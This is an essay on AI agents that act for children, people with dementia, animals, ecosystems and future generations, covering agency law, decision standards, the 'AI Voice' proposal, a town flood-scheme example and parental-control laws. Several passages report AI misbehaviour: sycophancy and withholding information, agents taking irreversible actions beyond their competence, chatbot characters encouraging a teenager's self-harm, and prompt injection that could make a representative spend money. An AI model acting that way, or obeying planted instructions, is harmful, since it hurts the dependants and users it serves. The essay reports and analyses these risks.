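# AI representation for children, future people and others who cannot direct an AI

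## Who cannot direct an AI, and what that changes

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. People use agents to buy groceries, book travel and write code, and most discussion of them assumes that the user is a competent adult. But agents also affect many who cannot instruct them, such as babies, people in the last stage of dementia, dairy cows, wetlands and people who will be born in 2090. Somebody else can still set up an agent on their behalf. An AI representative is an agent that speaks, files claims or makes decisions for someone who cannot direct it. For example, it might apply for a disabled adult's benefits or object to a planning application on behalf of a river.

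### Beneficiary, instructor and provider

A woman who asks an AI agent to book her a flight to Lisbon for under €200 knows what she wants, so she can check whether the booking is right. If the agent picks the wrong week, she can complain to the company that sells it, and if it happens again, she can cancel and try a competitor. She is both the instructor, who gives the agent its instructions and can change them, and the beneficiary, for whose sake it acts. The company that builds or runs the agent is the provider.

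This arrangement needs little outside policing, because the person harmed by a mistake can also notice it and act on it. Suppose instead that a father sets up an agent to manage his four-year-old daughter's disability allowance. He is the instructor and she is the beneficiary. If the agent misses the deadline for a claim, she loses the money and never hears of it. If he tells the agent to spend her allowance on his car and it reports that it has done so, he is satisfied and the provider sees a customer who renews, while the daughter has lost the money and is in no position to object.

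The law of agency, which governs employees, brokers, lawyers and others who act for someone else, also assumes a person in charge. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies that law to AI, using the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American common law. An agency relationship arises when a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. The four-year-old can neither give that agreement nor control the agent. At most, her father is the principal, in which case the agent owes its duties to him.

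That affects each of the agent's duties. An agent must tell the principal what the principal would want to know, including the agent's own breaches, but here it reports to the father, who may have ordered the breach. An agent must also interpret its instructions in light of what the principal wants and sometimes ask for clarification, and here it asks the father. Kolt adds that goals which are hard to turn into a performance metric before deployment are likely to be hard to measure afterwards, and a small child's welfare is surely one of those. He also cites research in which AI systems withheld information or behaved sycophantically. An ordinary user who falls for flattery suffers the consequences, but an instructor who falls for it can harm the beneficiary without noticing.

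Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think it is a mistake to apply agency law directly to software. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and they find that the duties of loyalty and of avoiding conflicts of interest are missing from current computer science. They want developers to add both to alignment training. They also point out that the word "responsible" does not specify to whom, and they answer from the standpoint of communities and individual users. Their answer includes a beneficiary who is not the user only as one member of the public among millions.

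### What each group can still do

Incapacity is rarely total. The table shows what is typical of each group for five abilities. Individuals differ a great deal, especially among adults with lifelong impairments, so the rows can guide questions about a particular person but cannot replace those questions.

| Group | Instruct | Give signals | Evaluate the work | Complain | Take over later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
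| Young children | No | Yes: crying, play, early speech | No, beyond liking or disliking a result | Only to adults nearby | Usually, at adulthood |
| Adolescents | In part, within legal limits | Yes | Often, for matters they know | Yes, though they often need an adult for formal steps | Usually, within a few years |
| Adults with lifelong impairment | From fully, with help, to not at all | Yes, though sometimes only close carers can read them | Varies as widely | Many can, often with help | Some can, for some decisions |
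| Adults losing capacity | Early on, then less and less | Yes, until very late | Fades, sometimes before the person notices | Fades | Rarely, but they could instruct earlier |
| Animals | No | Yes: approach, avoidance, calls, bodily stress | No | No, though they can resist or flee | No |
| Ecosystems | No | No, though people can measure their condition | No | No | No |
| Future people | No | No | Only after birth, looking back | Only after birth, often too late | Those born while the arrangement still runs |

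A signal gives a representative much less information than an evaluation would. A toddler who screams at the nursery door conveys something real, but she cannot say whether the agent compared enough nurseries or missed a subsidy. The representative also should not aim only to stop the screaming, because a tablet full of cartoons would quiet most toddlers whether or not the nursery suited them.

Only the last column divides the groups by when, if ever, they can judge or instruct a representative. A child who turns eighteen can read the records, dismiss the representative and perhaps sue the person who instructed it. That prospect gives the instructor a reason to be careful long before then, but only if somebody keeps the records. People born in 2090 may judge what an earlier generation's representative did, but they cannot recover a forest that it traded away. A cow will never be able to review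 what its representative did. For an adult with early dementia, the useful period comes first, while she can still say what she wants.

### Fiduciary duty and the two decision standards

The law has long dealt with trustees, guardians and others who manage another person's affairs without taking that person's orders. They owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for that person's benefit, with reasonable diligence and without using the position for their own gain. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel on the central difficulty, which is that fiduciaries are able to use their power for more purposes than they are allowed to. The father's agent, for example, is able to spend the allowance on his car, but under a fiduciary duty it may do so only if the spending serves his daughter, as it might if the car takes her to therapy. A court can enforce such a duty only against a person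 or an organisation, so whoever sets up a representative must decide which person or organisation bears it.

Fiduciary duty specifies whom to act for but not how to decide what is good for them. The two competing standards for deciding this are best interests, which means choosing what would be best for the beneficiary, and substituted judgement, which means choosing what the beneficiary would have chosen if able.

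An invented case shows how much they can differ. Ruth is 81 and has advanced dementia. She lives alone in a third-floor flat, among neighbours she has known for forty years, and she has fallen twice this winter. Her AI representative must recommend either that she stay, with a carer visiting three times a day, or that she move to a care home across the city.

Under the best-interests standard, the representative compares how Ruth, as she is now, would fare if she stayed or moved. It considers the risk of another fall, the medicines she misses, her sleep and appetite, and the pleasure she still shows when a neighbour calls. If her doctor thinks she will probably break a hip within the year, and she settled happily during two short stays at the home, the standard favours the move.

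Under substituted judgement, the evidence is instead what Ruth said and did while she was still competent. After an earlier fall, she turned down a ground-floor flat. She told her sister that she would rather have two years at home than five in an institution. On that evidence, she stays at home, and the risk of a fall gets only the weight she would have given it.

*The Double Edged Sword*, an essay on paternalism towards older people, gives the argument on Ruth's side. A policy that reduces the risks of old age may also take away a person's chance to shape their own life, and even a failed attempt to do so may be worth more to them than protection. But the essay is mostly about older people who can still choose. Ruth no longer can, so the argument applies to her only through what she said and did when she could.

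Each standard also requires information that some groups cannot supply. Substituted judgement relies on a person's past choices, which an infant does not have. The best interests standard requires an account of what is good for the beneficiary. People have a workable account for children and a rougher one for cows, but for a wetland somebody has to decide whether its good lies in the number of species, the flow of water or a return to some earlier state. Many adults with intellectual disabilities need neither standard for most decisions, because they can make and express their own decisions with help, a practice called supported decision-making.

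### Why intent alignment is not enough

Suppose the technical problem is solved and the father's agent has intent alignment, meaning that it tries to do what its instructor intends. That definition makes no reference to his daughter. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observed that alignment research had tended to focus on the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single human operator. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the view that an AI aligned to one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible, and that an AI aligned to several people should do the same for their aggregate preferences. Aligning an AI to more people does not help someone who is not one of them.

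The agent can do the daughter good only through somebody's intention. She gains a tireless advocate if her father wants what is good for her. But if he intends to spend her allowance, she gains nothing, and a more capable and obedient agent will leave her worse off than a clumsy one.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) asks whether alignment should take account of the interests of animals and people not yet born. It says that an AI aligned with present people's preferences could show concern for future people, provided present people care about them or have a stake in their welfare, but that this concern is likely to weaken for people in the more distant future. Theories that derive morality from a contract face a similar objection. An essay reprinted as The Animals Voice's *Animal Nations* argues that the rules of such a contract suit the signatories but are "not so good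 for anyone who is not asked to sign."

A provider can narrow the gap by restricting what any user may do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that there must at least be limits on what users can get AI systems to do to other users and to non-users. It cites a similar view from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that society should set broad bounds and users should choose within them. Such bounds could stop an agent from draining a child's savings, but they would not make it apply for a grant that nobody told it to look for.

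### Whether institutions will go on caring

These groups therefore depend on somebody with power intending their good. In an influential argument, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that such intentions have rested on institutions' need for people, which is less secure than kindness. They made the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) and restated it for a machine-learning conference later that year in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests because none of them could thrive without human participation. In their view, even if no AI seizes power, once machines become more competitive at labour, decision-making, artistic creation and even companionship, institutions can grow without people flourishing, and leaders at every level come under pressure to reduce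 human involvement.

David Duvenaud, a co-author, gave the historical version of the argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," and argued that competition between states did more for democracy than moral enlightenment did, because schooling and the vote made people more useful in war and at work.

This argument already partly describes the situation of the groups in the table. A person with profound impairments has little labour to withdraw, and someone who will be born in 2090 has none yet. Young children are a mixed case. A state that will need workers in twenty years has a reason to build schools now, but that reason would weaken if machines did the work. Being needed is also not enough to protect a group, since the meat industry cannot do without chickens and their lives are very bad. Workers and soldiers were protected because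 employers and governments needed their cooperation, which they could refuse to give.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the process would run as Kulveit and colleagues describe. He objects that their scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and shows society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects mobilisation, counter-mobilisation and possibly major conflict. The objection is fair where the people affected can organise. Adolescents and many disabled adults can and do, but infants and animals depend on others to organise for them.

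*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans would still own capital and live off it, and that without misaligned AI the likelier outcome is that a few people hold extreme power and everyone else is sidelined. Its author guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either that outcome or a catastrophe from misalignment. Whether a few humans or none hold power matters less to a child without property than to a shareholder, because the child depends on the goodwill of whoever holds power in both cases. If power is concentrated, fewer people can show her that goodwill. The same essay suggests that many problems of oversight could be fixed if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests, but someone else would still have to instruct the AI for people who cannot direct one.

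A good reply to all this is that these groups have always depended on others, who have sometimes served them well. Most parents look after their children without any contract or market pressure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose power in conversations with AI, does not treat such dependence as a disorder. It says that children appropriately defer to their parents, but that relationships of this kind can create a risk of harm, especially without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

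Public institutions have sometimes done well too. In *Elderly as Vulnerable*, Fineman (2012) notes that people over 65 were the poorest age group in the United States in 1935, when Congress passed the Social Security Act. By the time she wrote, after increases in benefits and the introduction of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, their poverty rate had fallen to 9% on the traditional measure. Most of them had left the workforce, so their labour can hardly explain the improvement.

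But the same figures put child poverty at 22%, against 14% for adults aged 18 to 64. Unlike children, older people vote. *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice* quotes writers who feared that an ageing electorate would neglect the young, and mentions a proposal to give parents an extra vote. Votes are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since pensions and family policy differ in many other ways. But the American record suggests that people who cannot speak for themselves do better when they share a programme with people who can. For example, people with advanced dementia receive Social Security pensions on the same terms as retirees who can write to their senators.

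The reply also relies on a feature of human care that an AI representative may lack. Dependants have often been treated well because someone did more than their instructions required, such as a nurse who reports a cruel guardian or a clerk who notices a missing form and rings the family. An agent that is only intent-aligned would do neither unless its instructor wanted it to. If agents take over that work, the beneficiary loses those people, and someone has to deliberately build a replacement for them into the arrangement.

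## Deciding whether an AI representative would help, and what powers it should have

An AI representative is one possible replacement, but it helps only if it changes what the people in power do. Scheuermann and Aristidou argue that it can in *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2024).

### The AI Voice proposal

Scheuermann and Aristidou start from a problem they call a "perspective deficit". Many decisions affect future generations and the natural environment, which cannot speak at the meetings where those decisions are made. They use "AI Voice" to mean the text, audio or video that a generative AI system produces on behalf of such a group. The system's inputs depend on the task. Before a meeting, it might compile comments from the people involved. To assess a city's expansion, it would analyse environmental data, model several ways of building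 and recommend the least damaging. Most commercial systems produce output that resembles their training data or extrapolates from it, so Scheuermann and Aristidou want biologists, climate advocates and other experts to interpret the results. Their closest example from the non-profit world is a London exhibition by the conservation charity WWF, in which an AI narrated possible futures for Britain's environment but did not have a seat in a meeting.

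Scheuermann and Aristidou sort the possible roles for an AI representative by two rights, the right to speak and the right to decide. A facilitator has neither right. It only draws up an agenda that reserves time for the absent group and keeps the discussion to that agenda. A consultant may speak but not decide. An optimizer decides without speaking, for example by dividing conservation money among projects according to ecological metrics. A collaborator does both, like a member of a wildlife board who proposes measures and votes on them. The optimizer's decisions are less objective than Scheuermann and Aristidou say, because whoever chooses the metric, such as the number of species or the quality of habitat, determines much of where the money goes.

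Scheuermann and Aristidou ask for three safeguards. Stakeholders and experts should help to develop the system, check its output and decide which rights it gets. Its users should disclose where they use it and what data it was trained on. The people in the meeting should know enough about AI to question what it produces. Even so, Scheuermann and Aristidou accept that giving the system a right to decide raises unsettled questions of moral and legal responsibility.

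Others have applied the idea to global governance. United Nations University's *Artificial Intelligence Models for Inclusive Participation in Policy Decision Making* (2025), a post from its Macau institute, proposes AI proxies for future generations in climate decisions, on the same three conditions. In *AI Agents in Global Governance* (2025), an article for Columbia University, Albrecht suggests that international organisations use proxies to assess needs where surveys are too dangerous, to train negotiators and to simulate talks between groups in conflict. He wants proxies to add to direct participation rather than replace it, because taking part is itself a right and builds trust. He also wants the communities concerned to be able to opt out. A baby or a river cannot opt out, so someone else would need the power to switch the proxy off.

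*Does the United Nations need agents?* (2025) describes Albrecht's test of one such proxy, "Amina", an avatar of a Sudanese refugee in a camp in Chad. He asked it 20 questions from four surveys that were not in its knowledge base, and it answered 16 correctly. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, even if they were a random sample. 404 Media, whose reporter talked to the avatar, expected controversy, since the UN regards the dehumanisation of refugees as a major problem. UNU-CPR, the research centre behind the trial, says it is not proposing such personas as ready solutions. Albrecht wants refugee-led organisations from Darfur to have the power to approve or change Amina.

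### Omitted or opposed

The case for AI Voice assumes that decision-makers would act differently if they heard from the missing group. Mills and Sætra argue in *Algorithms in the room* (*Technovation*, 2025) that whether they would depends on why the group is missing.

Some groups are "omitted, but not opposed". People can handle only so much information, so they rely on what comes easily to mind. When an official in a rich city considers sustainability, she may think of electric cars because she can picture the traffic, but never of the mines that supply the minerals. She has nothing against the people who live beside those mines, and a good summary of their situation might change her decision.

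Other groups are "opposed, whether omitted or not". Decision-makers would leave such a group out even if they knew all about it, because its interests conflict with their aims, their budget or their past investments. For example, councillors in a city that has spent heavily on roads may resist closing its centre to cars even if they all like children and know what exhaust fumes do to them.

In that situation a voice can even do harm. Mills and Sætra borrow the phrase "façade of inclusiveness" from the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who used it to describe global negotiations where developing countries have a seat but nobody listens to them. AI makes such a façade easy to create. A council could file forty pages of AI testimony as proof that it had considered children, then vote as it had always intended. Critics could no longer say that nobody had spoken for the children. Mills and Sætra also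 cite a study in which police officers tended to follow AI recommendations only when these matched what they already wanted to do.

Decision-makers may find it hard to tell whether an AI representative is only for show. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior, in which an AI argued against the group in some of the tasks. Members were more satisfied with the process and the outcome when the AI took part, and the junior members gained most. That is encouraging for junior members who are present. But a council might also feel better about its decision after hearing an AI object, even if the objection changed nothing, and an absent beneficiary cannot report whether they are satisfied.

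Defenders of AI Voice can point out that the proposal allows for deliberate exclusion. Stanford's summary of Scheuermann and Aristidou's article describes exclusion as "negligent or intentional", and two of the four roles they propose include a right to decide. However, a group's opponents are often the people who would have to grant its representative a vote.

A second defence, which Mills and Sætra take from Specian, is that AI gives poorer groups cheap expertise. An indigenous community could use it to answer an oil company's reports without hiring consultants. This helps groups whose members can use AI, but infants and marshes would have to rely on allies, who can use AI without anyone appointing an AI representative.

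Defenders can also say that poor representation is better than none. Phoebe Tickell, who developed the "interspecies council", takes this view, according to Infostart's *Megszólalt a nyírfa, panaszkodott a folyó* (2026). The article reports on a council in Oppdal, Norway, where 38 local people each spoke for an animal, a plant or another part of nature. But Tickell adds that it would be a failure to give nature a place only for show. A representative with only a right to speak can still put a warning on record, and decision-makers who ignored it may have to explain themselves if it comes true. This is more likely if the rules require them to publish the warning and answer it, which a right to speak does not include.

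### A ladder of powers

A representative could have several other powers between speaking and voting. The table lists six, roughly in order of how much damage a mistake can do.

| Power | What the representative may do | What a mistake costs | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give facts and forecasts to those deciding | A worse decision, if nobody checks the figures | Yes, until someone acts on the decision |
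| Speak | Argue for the beneficiary in the meeting | False views attributed to the beneficiary, or cover for a decision already made | Partly, since a correction may not reach everyone who heard the speech |
| Object, with a duty to reply | File an objection that the decision-maker must answer in writing before acting | Staff time and delay | The representative can withdraw the objection, but the lost time is gone |
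| Bring claims | Start a case before a court or tribunal | Legal fees, longer delay, perhaps a bad precedent | Only in part, since the fees and any precedent remain |
| Spend money | Pay for surveys, lawyers, land or care | The money, and whatever the beneficiary needed it for | Only if the recipient gives it back, though a cap limits the loss |
| Decide | Cast a vote or a veto | Whatever the wrong decision costs | A later vote can revise a budget, but cannot bring back an ancient wood |

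The order is not strict, because a wasted €50 does less harm than a false forecast that sinks a good scheme.

Current agents are poorly suited to the last two powers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents built on language models took irreversible actions that affected users, without recognising that they were exceeding their competence. It also describes prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text an agent will read, as a structural feature of these systems rather than a bug that developers can fix. If a representative reads letters from the public and also holds a payment card, anyone who writes to it can try to make it spend money.

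*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) provides separate evidence against giving AI systems a vote. It reviews 1,980 runs in which five AI agents discussed topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents' discussions scored about as well as human ones on qualities such as respect and justification. But the agents started with about a third of the diversity of views of human assemblies, and their views moved further apart during discussion, whereas people's views usually move closer together. The agents' preferences came to follow from their reasons only slightly more consistently, mostly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones. Flechtner concludes that such systems can support human reasoning but that the evidence does not justify treating them as independent participants. An advocate with a single brief needs less diversity than an assembly does, so these results are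 a stronger objection to letting an AI representative vote than to letting it inform the people who do.

Checking whether a representative would vote well is also difficult. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) observes that researchers usually score AI representatives against people's expressed preferences. This suits a delegate, which votes as people would, but not a trustee, which follows the best-interests standard. A representative of infants or future people has to be a trustee, so the usual scoring cannot test it.

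### A town council and a flood scheme

Suppose the lower streets of a town have flooded twice in five years. The council can build a concrete wall for €8 million, or pay €11 million for earth banks set back from the river, which would let the meadow upstream flood instead. In fifty years, the wall will need replacing for €20 million, while the banks will need only €2 million of work. The council's engineers count costs over thirty years, so the wall comes out cheaper. Some people want an AI representative for those who will live in the town after those thirty years.

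A representative with the power to inform could extend the calculation to fifty years. The banks would save €18 million in the fiftieth year. At a discount rate of 3% a year, that saving is worth €4.1 million today, which is more than the extra €3 million they cost to build. At 4% it is worth €2.5 million, so the wall is cheaper again. A representative that reported only the 3% result would mislead the council without saying anything false. It should give both results, and an engineer should check the €20 million.

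The council's reaction will help show whether it overlooked the later residents or opposes their interests. If thirty years was just the default in the engineers' spreadsheet, the councillors will probably start asking about year fifty. But if they have already promised the meadow to a housebuilder, they are likely to put the new figures in an appendix.

A speech would add little for councillors who had merely overlooked the later residents, because they now have what they need. Those who have promised the meadow might welcome one, since they could then record in the minutes that "future residents" had addressed them. Whatever the merits of simulating future people, the representative should present its case as an argument, not as testimony from someone living in 2080.

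A duty to reply puts more pressure on a reluctant council. The council might have 21 days to state which figures it disputes and why the housing matters more. It could reply with boilerplate, so someone outside the council needs the power to send back a poor answer. If the objection is mistaken, the town loses three weeks, which could matter a great deal just before the winter floods.

If the council broke that duty, a charity or a resident could bring a claim, and the AI could draft the papers. The claimant should be a person or an organisation, because a court may order the losing side to pay costs and software has no money to pay them. A baseless claim could leave the lower streets without protection for another winter.

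The representative could reasonably have €20,000 for a second survey of the meadow if a named person approved each payment. It should not have the power to buy the meadow or a vote on the council. If it misread a flood map and cast the deciding vote for the wall, the town could restore the riverbank only by demolishing the wall, and voters could not remove the representative at the next election. For this town, the evidence supports giving it the power to inform and, if the council proves reluctant, the power to object.

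### Comparing it with the alternatives

Before appointing a representative, the town should ask what would happen without one, a question that Albrecht calls the null hypothesis. Here, the council would vote on the thirty-year figures and build the wall. Having no representative would fail the later residents if the banks are the better scheme. But it would avoid the cost of setting one up, and the council couldn't use a representative to deflect criticism, since critics could still truthfully say that nobody had considered those residents.

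A human advocate, such as a retired hydrologist on a small fee, could walk the meadow, hear corridor talk about the housebuilder, refuse an improper instruction and resign in public. The AI would cost less and could read every flood study of the river overnight. Human advocates are a realistic option, since the National Infrastructure Commission for Wales has already tried a Nature Guardian in its meetings. If a competent person is willing, she should have the seat and use the AI for research.

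A law that required every council to assess flood schemes over a hundred years could do more for later residents than either kind of advocate, because it would also bind councillors who did not want to listen. The Welsh Government gave a similar answer when it declined to make nature a formal stakeholder, saying that existing laws already provided a clear framework (Johannes, 2026, *Report calls for nature to 'have a seat at the table'*). But a legal duty is weak unless somebody can enforce it. Powys County Council's charter for the River Wye, quoted in Foster's *Wye not?*, is non-statutory and does not confer enforceable rights of the kind that some countries grant. An AI could make a statutory duty more effective by checking every assessment and alerting a person who can sue.

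### When not to appoint one

An appointer can start with the power to inform and add others if decision-makers ignore accurate information. But nobody should appoint an AI representative at all if any of the following is true:

- The beneficiary can take part, with help if necessary. Mills and Sætra's most immediate recommendation is to involve the group itself. Money for an avatar of a disabled teenager would be better spent on getting her to the meeting.
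- The decision-makers oppose the beneficiary's interests, and the representative could only inform or speak.
- An enforceable rule or a willing human advocate would do the job at a cost that the organisation can afford.
- Nobody independent knows enough about the beneficiary to notice the representative's mistakes. Mills and Sætra point out that people who need AI to learn about a group are badly placed to spot its errors.
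- No named person or organisation is liable for what the representative does and able to switch it off.
- Someone would use the appointment as a reason to cancel a consultation or dismiss a person who already speaks for the beneficiary.

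## Setting up an agent for a child

A family, school or court that gives a child an AI representative must decide who instructs it. The answer changes as the child grows, and at any age it can be different for a homework question than for surgery. Most of the principles for deciding come from an international treaty and an English court case.

### The Convention and the Gillick test

Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989). Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in decisions about children by courts, legislatures, public authorities and welfare institutions. The word "a" leaves room for other considerations, such as the safety of a younger brother. The article applies to software companies only through national law.

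Article 5 requires states to respect parents' right to direct and guide a child in a way that fits her evolving capacities, so their direction gives way to her own say as she matures. Article 12 gives any child who can form views the right to express them on all matters that affect her, and those views must carry due weight for her age and maturity. This doesn't give her the right to decide. For example, a seven-year-old may tell the agent which parent she wants to live with, but she can't order it to file for custody.

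The Gillick test determines when a child can decide for herself. In 1980 the British health department told doctors that they could, in exceptional cases, give a girl under 16 contraceptive advice without telling her parents. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters, sued, and in 1985 the House of Lords ruled against her by three to two. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctor proposes. The test applies to one child and one decision at a time, so a girl may pass it for a blood test but not for heart surgery. Later English judgments limited the test by allowing courts to override a competent minor's refusal of treatment.

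A doctor applies the test by talking to the girl, but an agent usually has only her typed words, and a 12-year-old can paste in a fluent answer from another chatbot. The agent can answer general health questions without applying the test, but it should send her to a nurse or doctor when a decision depends on her competence.

The schedule below applies these principles to an agent. Under English statute, people can consent to medical treatment at 16. The other ages are starting points, which an appointer should adjust for the particular child.

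| Decision | Under 7 | 7 to 12 | 13 to 15 | 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork, reading, play | Parent | Child, within the parent's limits | Child, within looser limits | Child |
| Ordinary health care | Parent | Parent | Child, if a professional finds her competent for that decision; otherwise parent | Child |
| Benefits, savings, spending | Parent | Parent, except pocket money | Parent for benefits; child for small sums and her own earnings | Child, with a parent's approval above a set amount |
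| Who may read her messages | Parent | Parent, with the child's knowledge | Child, except for alerts about serious danger | Child, with the same exception |
| Major or irreversible steps, such as settling a lawsuit | Parent, with an outside check | Parent, with an outside check | Parent and child together, or a court if they disagree | Parent and child together, or a court if they disagree |
| Seeking help against an adult | Child or an independent person | Child or an independent person | Child or an independent person | Child or an independent person |

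Wherever the parent instructs, the agent should still ask for the child's view if she can give one, and record it.

### The argument over parental control

The case for having parents instruct a child's agent is partly that companies have failed to warn them about risks to their children. The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* describes J.F., an autistic boy whose parents had banned social media and blocked every app rated above 12+. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, was rated 12+, and he downloaded it at 15 without their knowledge. According to the family's lawsuit, its characters encouraged him to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents would be justified. The institute also cites Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. OpenAI's moderation system had flagged more than 300 of his messages for self-harm, but according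 to the complaint, his parents received no notification.

The institute wants companies to create custodial accounts, which would link a minor's account to a parent's by default and give the parent "the final say". Parents could choose weekly summaries or immediate alerts. They could also type rules in plain words, such as that the AI should only teach maths. The institute argues that parents should make these choices because companies profit from keeping children engaged and families differ over matters such as sex education.

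The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), which Ted Cruz and three colleagues introduced in April, would write a similar arrangement into federal law. Children under 13 would need a family account, and teenagers would need a parent's consent, which the parent could later withdraw. Parents could also choose a family account for a teenager. Cruz said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control* that Congress could "put parents back in control." The committee later approved the bill unanimously, according to its announcement, *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

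*The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticizes the bill as a "one-size-fits-all mandate" for teenagers. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* adds that the bill would require companies to close accounts that lack a family account or consent, but is vague about how they should verify who the parent is. That vagueness would matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an estranged father who passed as the guardian could use the agent to take over a benefits claim.

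Another objection concerns the effect of surveillance on the child. For *Protection or Punishment?* (2021), Ge Wang and colleagues at Oxford examined 58 Android parental-control apps and 3,264 user reviews. The apps differed in how finely a parent could set restrictions, how much of the app's activity the child could see, and whether the app helped parent and child talk. The group has since turned to designs that build children's autonomy. This suggests that an agent should show a teenager every rule that applies to her and let her ask for a change.

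Supporters and critics of these proposals agree that families differ, but they disagree about whether a teenager should have any private space that her parent can't access. The two lawsuits are stronger evidence for alerts than for transcripts, since a single alert about those 300 messages could have warned Adam Raine's parents. Alerts can also be too broad. The institute's suggested trigger words include "anxiety" and "sex", which would flag many ordinary teenage conversations.

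### What parents say they want

Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 for *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*. The researchers used a language model to write 160 exchanges between a child and a chatbot, then narrowed these to 66 by hand. Four other parents rated the 66 for realism and for how much each would worry them. The researchers kept 12 that seemed realistic and drew varying levels of concern. In 45-minute sessions, the 24 parents went through as many of the 12 as they could and said what troubled them, how they would change the chatbot's reply, and what they would want to know.

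Twenty parents wanted an alert when something worrying came up, 13 wanted full transcripts afterwards, and eight wanted summaries. Only one wanted to sit beside the child throughout. Parents of younger children asked for transcripts more often, which fits the schedule above. Nineteen parents wanted the chatbot to reply by correcting the child's understanding, 17 by asking what she meant or supporting her emotionally, 16 by sending her to a parent or other help, and 14 by refusing or removing something.

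A parent tended to want the same people to see the same things in every scenario, but wanted different replies in each. Whoever appoints the agent could therefore agree with the family once on who sees what for each child, and review that as the child grows. A single rule for replies would fit much less well.

The sample was too small to represent parents in general, and the researchers interviewed no children. They also acknowledge that the examples may have steered the parents towards particular worries. None of the 12 scenarios involved a medical question that a teenager might reasonably want to keep private, and the AI did nothing except reply in all of them.

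### What parents can see, change and switch off

California's governor signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. The law covers companion chatbots (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) and gives parents control over a few protective settings. Its definition of these chatbots depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so it probably includes some general-purpose chatbots (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

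New York restricted the product instead. Its governor signed a law on 28 October that prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features for under-18s, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) gives parents no controls and no power to waive the ban.

OpenAI places users in the teen version of ChatGPT if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026). Parents can manage settings after linking accounts, but *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT version designed for teenagers* (Çanakcı, 2026) reports that they generally can't see conversations.

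| What a parent can do | Adam's Law, California | New York law | ChatGPT for Teens | CHATBOT Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read conversations | The law requires no transcript access, but leaves room for a data request under state privacy law | No provision | Generally no | Yes, the full record in a family account |
| Receive alerts | In a suicide or self-harm crisis, the company must alert a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line | No provision | In limited cases, when there are signs of serious self-harm risk | When the child tries to get round a control |
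| Change settings | Memory, notifications, the one-hour session limit and the two-hour daily limit | No provision | Close to a dozen settings, including memory and sensitive content | Time, rewards, notifications, payments, unprompted output and memory |
| Switch it off | Yes, for a child under 16 | No provision | Individual features, and all use during set hours | Yes for a teenager, by withdrawing consent |
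| Start date | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | 1 January 2027 | 18 August 2026 | None yet |

A parent needs the teenager's cooperation to link their ChatGPT accounts. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* explains that the teenager must accept the invitation. When OpenAI first launched parental controls, the teenager could also unlink the accounts, and OpenAI would then notify the parent, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches parental controls for ChatGPT to protect teens*. Parents also don't control every setting on a linked account. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* found that a teenager could still make the chatbot's tone warmer and more enthusiastic.

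### Chatbots that talk and agents that act

Nearly all these rules concern what a chatbot says to a child who is using it. If a father runs an agent to manage his four-year-old daughter's allowance, she isn't a user, so neither state law protects her as one. The two-hour limit in Adam's Law applies to time spent chatting, so it doesn't restrict an agent that files a benefits claim overnight.

Some of the rules could also hinder a useful representative. The New York text bars a covered chatbot from using what a minor told it about her health or personal life in an earlier session, or more than 12 hours before. It also bars the chatbot from implying that it has a professional relationship with her. A representative that talked to a disabled girl about her care might break both rules by remembering her diagnosis and calling itself her advocate. Exemptions exist for tools that can't discuss anything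 outside a narrow purpose, but it is unclear which tools qualify. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. Until regulators clarify them, it is safer for a human advocate to talk to the child and use the agent for the paperwork.

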